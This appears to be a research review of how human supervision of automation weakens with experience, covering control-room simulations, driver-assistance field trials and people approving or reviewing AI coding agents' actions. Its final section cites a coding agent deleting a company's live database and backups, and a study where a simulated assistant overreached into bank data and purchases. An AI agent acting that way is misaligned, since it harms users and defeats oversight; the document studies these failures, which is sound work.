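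The caution may have been wearing off a little. Of the students who had seen a failure at the start, none followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and two did after 20. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, and the experiment lasted only two hours, so it can't show whether the caution would last through a month of correct diagnoses.

Some people keep using automation after it fails. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let automation sort letters from numbers. The proportion of students using the automation did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. However, Riley measured whether people left the automation on, whereas the Berlin researchers measured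 whether people checked it. A person can reasonably keep using a faulty aid while watching it more closely.

### Looking without seeing

Checking rates of 92.0% and 97.4% seem too close to account for error rates of 20.4% and 4.5%. Part of the explanation is that many of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

In the experiment with 56 students, this was true of 11 of the 18 who went wrong. Manzey and colleagues found that while AFIRA was right, the students who would later catch its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When AFIRA was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down, presumably because they had seen something that did not fit, while the others kept their usual pace.

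With the 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA were right, when it had been much too low. The fifth student remembered all the contradictory evidence but could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

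The researchers call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The students kept up the checking routine they had learned but no longer took in what it showed them. Because the questions came after the decision, a few students may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The unchanged pace in the other experiment makes misremembering less likely as a general explanation.

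This makes it hard to tell whether supervision has fallen. Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers, and the Berlin students could open every relevant reading without taking it in. A record of clicks would have shown that these students checked everything they should have.

### Training with failures

If seeing a failure keeps people alert, trainers could deliberately show them failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with 24 students on an earlier version of the same simulation, and analysed the results of 23. They warned every student that AFIRA could fail. During training, AFIRA handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure that the students found out.

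In the test that followed, AFIRA handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard a warning did not notice the fault before it became critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also checked the system more often when all seemed well, clicking on about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. When AFIRA missed another alarm three faults later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice, so one missed alarm during the test had taught the first group about as much as training had taught the second.

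The benefit did not extend to AFIRA's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them. AFIRA misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with nearly equal numbers from each group. By then, every student had worked with an AFIRA that had missed two alarms in the past hour and a half. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses during training made students check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch for missed alarms.

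The students treated AFIRA's alarms and its diagnoses as separate systems with separate track records. This makes some sense, because one part of a machine can work while another is faulty. But it means trainers have to anticipate each kind of failure, since people will be least prepared for the kind nobody anticipated.

Such training also reduces errors without eliminating them. Two of the 44 students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the larger experiment still accepted one later. A second overseer may not prevent these errors either, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

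Some people may need the training more than others. In the 2008 experiment, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, when AFIRA was still right, while those who missed it had opened only 49%. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines. Those who scored higher for "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring an automated system. They also did worse at a manual tracking task, so the questionnaire may partly measure how attentive people are in general.

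### Pilots and real flight decks

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and the Berlin students were on their second or third day with the system. There are fewer studies of professionals, but they do not suggest that expertise removes the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots without it, often following it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Much like the Berlin students who had looked at the nitrogen flow, pilots in a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens looked at the display showing the automation's mode and still made errors about it.

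Field evidence is thin. Gawron summarises an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of reports from people in aviation. Failure to monitor was the biggest problem among the errors in which someone lost track of the situation. The most common reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. This supports the laboratory findings about competing tasks. But the database contains only problems that someone reported, and omits flights on which a crew monitored badly and landed safely, so it can't show how often crews stop checking or whether they do so after a run of uneventful flights.

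A more recent laboratory study, *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, measured the brain activity of people supervising an automated system and found that the activity associated with monitoring its performance weakened the longer they worked. The researchers hope that such a signal could one day warn that an operator has stopped following what the system is doing. The signal would not show why the operator had stopped, because tiredness, boredom and growing confidence in the system could all weaken it.

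The short sessions are probably the most serious limitation. Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects they produced in a few hours usually develop over months or years, and that they can't tell how this affected their results. The students were also paid a fixed €70, and nobody was at risk of suffocating in the simulated spacecraft. Professionals have more to lose, and they have procedures and colleagues that keep them checking. They also go much longer without a failure than the students in Berlin, whose longest run was 20 correct diagnoses.

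## How drivers behave as they get used to driver assistance

The Berlin students supervised a simulated spacecraft for a couple of hours, whereas car researchers can follow ordinary drivers for weeks on real roads as the drivers supervise a system whose failure could injure them.

### What partial automation asks of a driver

A car with partial automation steers within its lane and controls its speed. The standards body SAE International calls this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) explain in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* that a Level 2 driver still has to detect and respond to whatever happens on the road, and remains responsible if the automation fails.

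A car has to infer a driver's attention from signs it can measure. Cabrall and colleagues compared seven manufacturers' systems from around 2017. Most relied on the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver. Tesla's had the most stages of warning, beginning with a message to hold the wheel and ending about 37 seconds later with the car slowing down and its hazard lights flashing. Infiniti's appeared to do nothing about an inattentive driver.

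### Ten drivers in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research body funded by American insurers, and MIT studied how drivers' attention changes with practice. They lent volunteers near Boston cars fitted with cameras and told them to drive as they normally would for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel.

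People still quote an earlier version of the results. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally covered 20 drivers, half of them in Range Rovers. It reported that disengagement in the Volvos more than doubled over the month, and that drivers used to Pilot Assist were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo videos, had them recoded, and dropped the Range Rover drivers. The corrected figures are more than 3 times for disengagement and 17 times for taking both hands off the wheel. The correction notice compares both with the start of the study, but the 17 seems to be a comparison with manual driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten Volvo drivers, found that once they were used to Pilot Assist,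 their odds of taking both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times those when driving manually in the same two weeks, and 9.6 times those when using Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

These ratios come from small amounts of hands-off driving. With Pilot Assist on, the drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second. But the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for only about an hour on the analysed highways in the second fortnight, so 6.2% is less than four minutes. The 95% interval for the ratio of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88. These drivers very probably did take their hands off more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but the size of the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

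### Two more groups

The 2024 report also covers 19 new drivers in the same two cars. Its group A is the 2021 sample with the videos coded slightly differently, so only groups B and C are new evidence. The table shows the share of time drivers spent doing something distracting with their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
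| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually. They seem to have watched the new system carefully at first and then relaxed. Group A mostly returned to its ordinary level of distraction, at 18.8%, which is not significantly different from its 16.8% in manual driving. Group B became much more distracted than in manual driving, mainly by eating and grooming. Its drivers used electronics less than before and almost never let go of the wheel, so a study that measured only phone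 use and hand position would have missed the change.

Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Some people may never go through a careful phase, or group C's could have been too short to show up in a comparison by fortnight. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours on the analysed roads, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If people relax after half an hour with the system, most of group C could have done so within days. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, also suggests that group C relaxed sooner because its drivers spent so much time on highways, where the system works well.

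The researchers also recruited and trained the groups differently. Groups A and B commuted five days a week, with at least half an hour of highway driving each way, while group C had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week. The training scripts for groups A and B emphasised the system's limits. Group C heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate the system before trying it. Group C may therefore have started with some of the confidence that the others had to gain by driving.

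The software also changed between groups. An update in June 2017, between groups A and B, kept the automatic steering on in places where it had previously dropped out, such as curves and exits without lane lines. In the control-room experiments, people watched an automated system less closely when its reliability was constant, so steering that dropped out less often might have made groups B and C less watchful. A second update, before group C started, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. In the second fortnight, group C's drivers took both hands off the wheel for about 4 seconds at a time on average, compared with 11 in group A, but they were still the most distracted. The three groups were small and differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

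Some of the rise in distraction in groups A and B may come from a change in who was using the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously and then decided not to use it. Those still using it in the second fortnight would be the more relaxed drivers, so average distraction would go up even if no individual driver became more distracted.

Automatic steering seems to affect distraction more than automatic speed control does. The Volvos also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. When drivers used cruise control alone, their distraction changed less over the month, and not always in the same direction.

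### Learning the reminder

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what happens when a car reminds people to pay attention. They gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention by checking for a slight turning force on the wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it began to beep, usually after about 15 seconds. Finally, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

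The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, all but 72 of which ended at the first stage. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage warnings rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The videos suggest that the drivers had learned how the warnings worked, though the figures for escalated warnings alone might give the impression that they had become more attentive. Around the first reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

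The number of reminders alone is a poor measure of inattention, because about half of them came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in the first week, but only 43% by the fourth. If those shares also hold for the warnings that analysts couldn't code, first reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 per 1,000 miles to about 189, while the overall rate of first reminders rose by only 26%.

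Nudging the steering wheel satisfies the sensor whether or not the driver has looked up, so a driver can get better at nudging in time without knowing any more about the traffic. The reminders also distracted drivers, who spent 77% of their time looking at the road just before a first reminder but only 56% during it, because many looked at the central screen where it appeared. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that if a car trains drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

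Mueller and colleagues are more positive about the reminders than this might suggest. Drivers had fewer long lapses, the most dangerous kind, as the month went on. Even the driver with 12 lockouts responded faster over time. But the drivers also had more short lapses, and IIHS points out that these can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The study doesn't show which effect was larger, because the analysts examined only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side, and for about a third of the first reminders they couldn't tell where the driver was looking.

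### Getting used to the automation or to the car

Drivers choose when to turn automation on. If they do so mainly on quiet stretches of road, where they would be more likely to pick up a phone anyway, comparing automated with manual driving will make the automation look worse than it is. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial designed to deal with this. Thirty people new to partial automation commuted around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks in one of five car models. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told them not to use the automation. The analysts coded the drivers' behaviour without knowing whether the automation was on.

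The results depended heavily on which manual driving the automation was compared with. Drivers texted more and looked more tired with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand. Compared with the days when they had to drive by hand, the only clear increase was in listening to the radio. Drivers were less likely to use the automation in bad weather, heavy traffic or roadworks. Smartphone use rose over the weeks, but the researchers found no sign that it rose faster with the automation on. They concluded that people were probably getting used to the car.

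This could explain part of the Volvo results, since groups A and C also became more distracted when driving by hand. But it can't easily explain why distraction with Pilot Assist roughly tripled in groups A and B while distraction in manual driving changed much less. The Salt Lake City analysts recorded activities and signs of tiredness but not where drivers were looking, and a trial with 30 people could miss a moderate effect. Texting was also unusually rare in the first week, which may account for its entire increase. The cars' warnings did become more frequent with experience, as in the Tesla study, and Cooper and colleagues took this to mean that drivers supervised the automation in a more relaxed way.

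Practice doesn't always make supervision feel easier. Reagan and colleagues describe a study by McDonnell and others in which drivers, after six weeks of use, had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. On simple stretches of interstate, though, their workload with the automation was lower than it had been at the start.

### What a few dozen volunteers can show

Each group in these trials was so small that one unusual driver could change the result. In group C, for example, one driver who steered with a leg accounted for 87% of the hands-free time with adaptive cruise control in the second fortnight. The trials show that some new users become less attentive within a month and others are inattentive almost from the start. They don't show how common either pattern is among all drivers, or what happens after a year.

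The volunteers also knew that cameras were recording them in a car they didn't own, which probably made them more careful than usual. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by Morando and others that found far more hands-free driving among Tesla drivers than Reagan's team had seen in the Volvos. Some Tesla owners interviewed by Nordhoff and others described defeating the car's sensors to stop its prompts to steer. On the other hand, people who volunteer to test new technology may be unusually keen on it.

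These trials, like Bailey and Scerbo's flight simulation, can't separate the effect of the system's growing record of success from other effects of time, such as familiarity with the car, the commute and the cameras.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Even a driver who obeys every reminder may fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, but neither precaution was enough.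 The Berlin students made a similar mistake when they opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, although the drivers may have seen the danger and waited too long for the car to respond.

Google had already stopped developing a system that relied on drivers to take over, after an early trial in which employees used its self-driving cars on freeways. The employees had promised to keep watching the road, but video from inside the cars showed some of them doing other things, and the company later said that one had fallen asleep. Google then concentrated on cars that would not need a driver. This is the company's own account and gives no rate of inattention, but the employees who stopped watching did so even though they knew they were testing unfinished technology.

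People who are paid to supervise an automated car can also become inattentive. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a professional operator behind the wheel to intervene if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber, which had left her to supervise the car alone for hours at a time, for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their complacency.

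### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera can detect a driver who nudges the wheel while looking at a phone. The Teslas in the 2024 study had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor attention. Newer versions do, including Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals but still requires drivers to watch the road. A camera probably would not have flagged Victor's drivers, though, because they were looking at the object they hit.

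Some people evidently get past the cameras as well. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote a letter citing 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had tested the safeguards against drivers who cover the camera or defeat it with hats and sunglasses. The videos can't show how common this is, because people don't post videos of drivers who stay awake. Cooper and colleagues add that some drivers who fall asleep with the automation on might have fallen asleep without it and gone off the road.

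Tesla has also considered removing reminders for experienced drivers. According to *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023), a Twitter user argued that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving shouldn't have to see reminders to hold the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said that an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into it. The change would have permitted less supervision by the drivers who had had the most time to become less attentive.

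NHTSA has two large open investigations of Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 it began examining 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that the system may not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. If the car gives no warning in fog, the driver has to notice the danger unaided, after a long period of rarely having to intervene.

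### Whether distraction has led to crashes

Good evidence shows that distraction is dangerous when people drive by hand. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. With partial automation, the car may brake or steer when a distracted driver does not, so each glance could add less risk. But a driver who feels protected may look away more often and for longer. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether people are safer with partial automation.

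Ian Reagan said in 2020 that in every investigation he had seen of a fatal crash involving partial automation, investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor. This is strong evidence that inattention contributes to some deaths, but like the aviation incident reports, these investigations leave out trips that ended safely, so they cannot show how much partial automation raises or lowers overall risk. IIHS noted that year that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a safety benefit from adding automatic steering to adaptive cruise control. Claims Journal reported in April 2026 that the NTSB had said hands-free systems do not improve safety.

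Automation can be on during a crash without having caused it, and it can be hard to establish even whether it was on. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The article also reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology in the past decade, and that people died in more than a dozen of those crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further reports to NHTSA, but the public versions are redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell what the driver was doing.

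Police records miss most phone use before crashes. IIHS compared them with data from safe-driving apps and found that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police had recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. The field trials measured distraction much better, but the Volvo trial analysed only about 8,600 miles and the Tesla study about 12,000. That is far too few to compare crash rates, because even a driver who was distracted the whole time would have a good chance of not crashing over those distances.

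## How people supervise AI agents as experience grows

A driver using partial automation can supervise it in essentially one way, by watching the road. Someone working with an AI agent can check it in several ways and may drop one while keeping another. People who approve fewer actions one by one may have started checking in some other way.

### Permission prompts and code review

Most of the evidence is about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which read and edit a project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code stops for the user's approval before it changes a file or runs a command. A user who turns on auto-approve can still watch the agent and interrupt it.

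Code review happens after the agent has written the code. In many software projects, anyone who wants to change the shared code submits the proposed changes as a pull request. Another person reads it and then approves it, asks for changes, or just leaves comments, sometimes on particular lines. Programmers reviewed each other's work this way long before agents began submitting pull requests. The reviewer sees the finished code but usually not the commands the agent ran while writing it, so they may not know if one of those commands deleted a file that isn't listed in the pull request.

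### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

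Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it runs. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own employees, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

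But turns vary in length. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a novice at the task typically led to about 5 actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. If new users' turns are as long as novices' and experienced users' turns are as long as experts', new users interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. This comparison is rough because an expert at a task can be new to Claude Code. Still, experienced users could interrupt nearly twice as many turns as new users without watching each action more closely.

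Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that they don't intervene much more often than new users. Nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns needed an interruption.

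Some actions are also too fast for anyone to interrupt. Yue had a few minutes to reach her computer, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Claude Code's default settings could explain part of the trend, because everyone starts with permission prompts, including people who would have preferred auto-approve from the first day. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The users with 750 sessions were unusually active. The study counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day by the time it appeared in February. They may have been readier to auto-approve from the start, so a changing mix of users could explain part of the rise, as it could in the Volvo trial. The number of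 users doubled between January and mid-February, and all the figures come from the company that sells the product.

The later study gives some support to the idea that people change how they supervise. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts handed over more work per prompt and succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice.

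In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and then studied developers' discussions on Reddit. They found that developers put more effort into planning, wrote down reusable guidance, and gave some of the supervision to other agents. Careful planning can prevent mistakes that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. But when one agent checks another, there is less human supervision unless a person also checks the reviewing agent.

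### A sudden change at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has reported a faster change. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog that relays Cursor's report, the share of agents' changes that reached a commit (a saved step in the project's history) without the user separately accepting them rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% by 16 May. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* adds that most of the rise happened in about a month, around the release of the models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

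Gradual personal experience can't easily explain such a jump, because people had used the new models for a few weeks at most. Many were presumably relying on what others said or on their experience with older models. Some may have noticed that the new models made fewer mistakes.

The Pragmatic Engineer describes these users as developers who no longer personally check the code. The figure doesn't establish that, because a developer can skip the acceptance step and read the change afterwards, or leave it to a colleague who reviews the pull request.

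Companies also choose how much checking their users start with. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor now uses an automated reviewer by default for new users, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user with a request. New Cursor users therefore approve few actions even before they have had a chance to build trust in the agent, whereas new Claude Code users have to decide to stop approving.

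Heavy users also divide their attention. In the most engaged group of Cursor users, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Competing tasks weakened checking in the control-room experiments. The typical pull request has more than doubled in size since January, so Cursor's users also have more to check.

### What a 93% acceptance rate means

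Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Gomes and McPeak report the same problem at Cursor. Approval fatigue may well be real, but the 93% figure isn't good evidence for it. If 7% of requests were bad, users who refused exactly those would have the same acceptance rate as users who refused 7% at random and let through nearly every bad request.

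Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests the user should have refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) made this possible by using a simulated assistant that handled a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. None of the participants worked in software. The 34 who had to approve or reject each action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of those that went beyond the tasks.

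They accepted only about 73% of requests overall, because so many of the simulation's requests went too far. If only one request in 50 had gone too far, the same people would have accepted 93% of all requests while still approving 40% of the bad ones. A vendor looking only at acceptance rates could not tell them from perfect overseers.

People may accept an out-of-scope request even when they are paying attention. With nothing real at stake in either case, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

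Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Yan had another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could allow each kind, forbid it, or have the assistant ask every time, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope requests that reached them. This isn't a clean comparison, because people never saw requests of the kinds they had forbidden, and Yan recruited some of this group later. The study also took about 11 minutes, too short to produce the fatigue of clicking "approve" for weeks.

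People approve without much thought for other reasons too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Some prompts also tell users too little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that auto-approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who accepts it permits whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt closely would not help much. Like the aviation incident reports, these reports can't show how much auto-approval increases the risk.

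### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Reviews of open-source code are public, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, with a median of 17, during about seven months of 2025.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, and most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. When the researchers instead sorted all the reviews into ten stages of experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. This larger increase is less reliable because the last stage may not contain the same mix of people as the first, and the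 most prolific reviewers may dominate it.

Over the same ten stages, inline comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the changes. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting the code less after many good experiences without deciding to.

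Yu and colleagues favour habituation, made worse by workload, as the explanation. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it appears, because an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes. Someone who approves more will therefore comment less, even if they read just as carefully. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

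The evidence on workload is mixed. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog. But reviewers were not clearly more likely to approve after longer delays, and the delay doesn't measure reading time because it includes the wait before a reviewer looked at the request.

In January 2025, people approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same projects. By June, approvals of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. This pattern could have arisen because reviewers grew used to agents, because agents improved, or because agents took over the easy changes and left people with the difficult ones.

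Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved, which is the main gap in their study. The agents received updates during 2025, but in the statistical models, approvals followed a reviewer's experience more than the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the code. However, experience and date rise together, and 17 reviews is a small number for separating their effects. Reviewers who also write the agent's instructions may get better at it with practice, so the code they receive could improve with their experience too.

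### Care with code and with commands

Developers can review an agent's code carefully and still pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, but the difference was not significant.

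The 61% may overstate the problem, because it includes any developer who approved even one of seven types of action without close review. Developers most often did this for access to the internet and connected tools (36%), and least often for the reading of passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Some may have known that a particular action could do little harm. That explanation is less reassuring for the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could injure people or cause other serious harm. They reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types.

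Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve actions freely may run into more incidents, while knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. But the knowledge evidently wasn't enough to make these developers careful, much as a warning that AFIRA could fail affected the Berlin students less than seeing it fail.

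The survey also offers evidence on whether people replace approvals with closer watching. Fifty-seven percent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, and they used no more safeguards. The developers were describing their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general, so their answers are not enough to refute the evidence from Anthropic's records of actual use.

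### Errors planted in an agent's work

None of these usage records show which mistakes people should have caught. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting errors. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six Python programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

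Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Overseers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they have checked enough.

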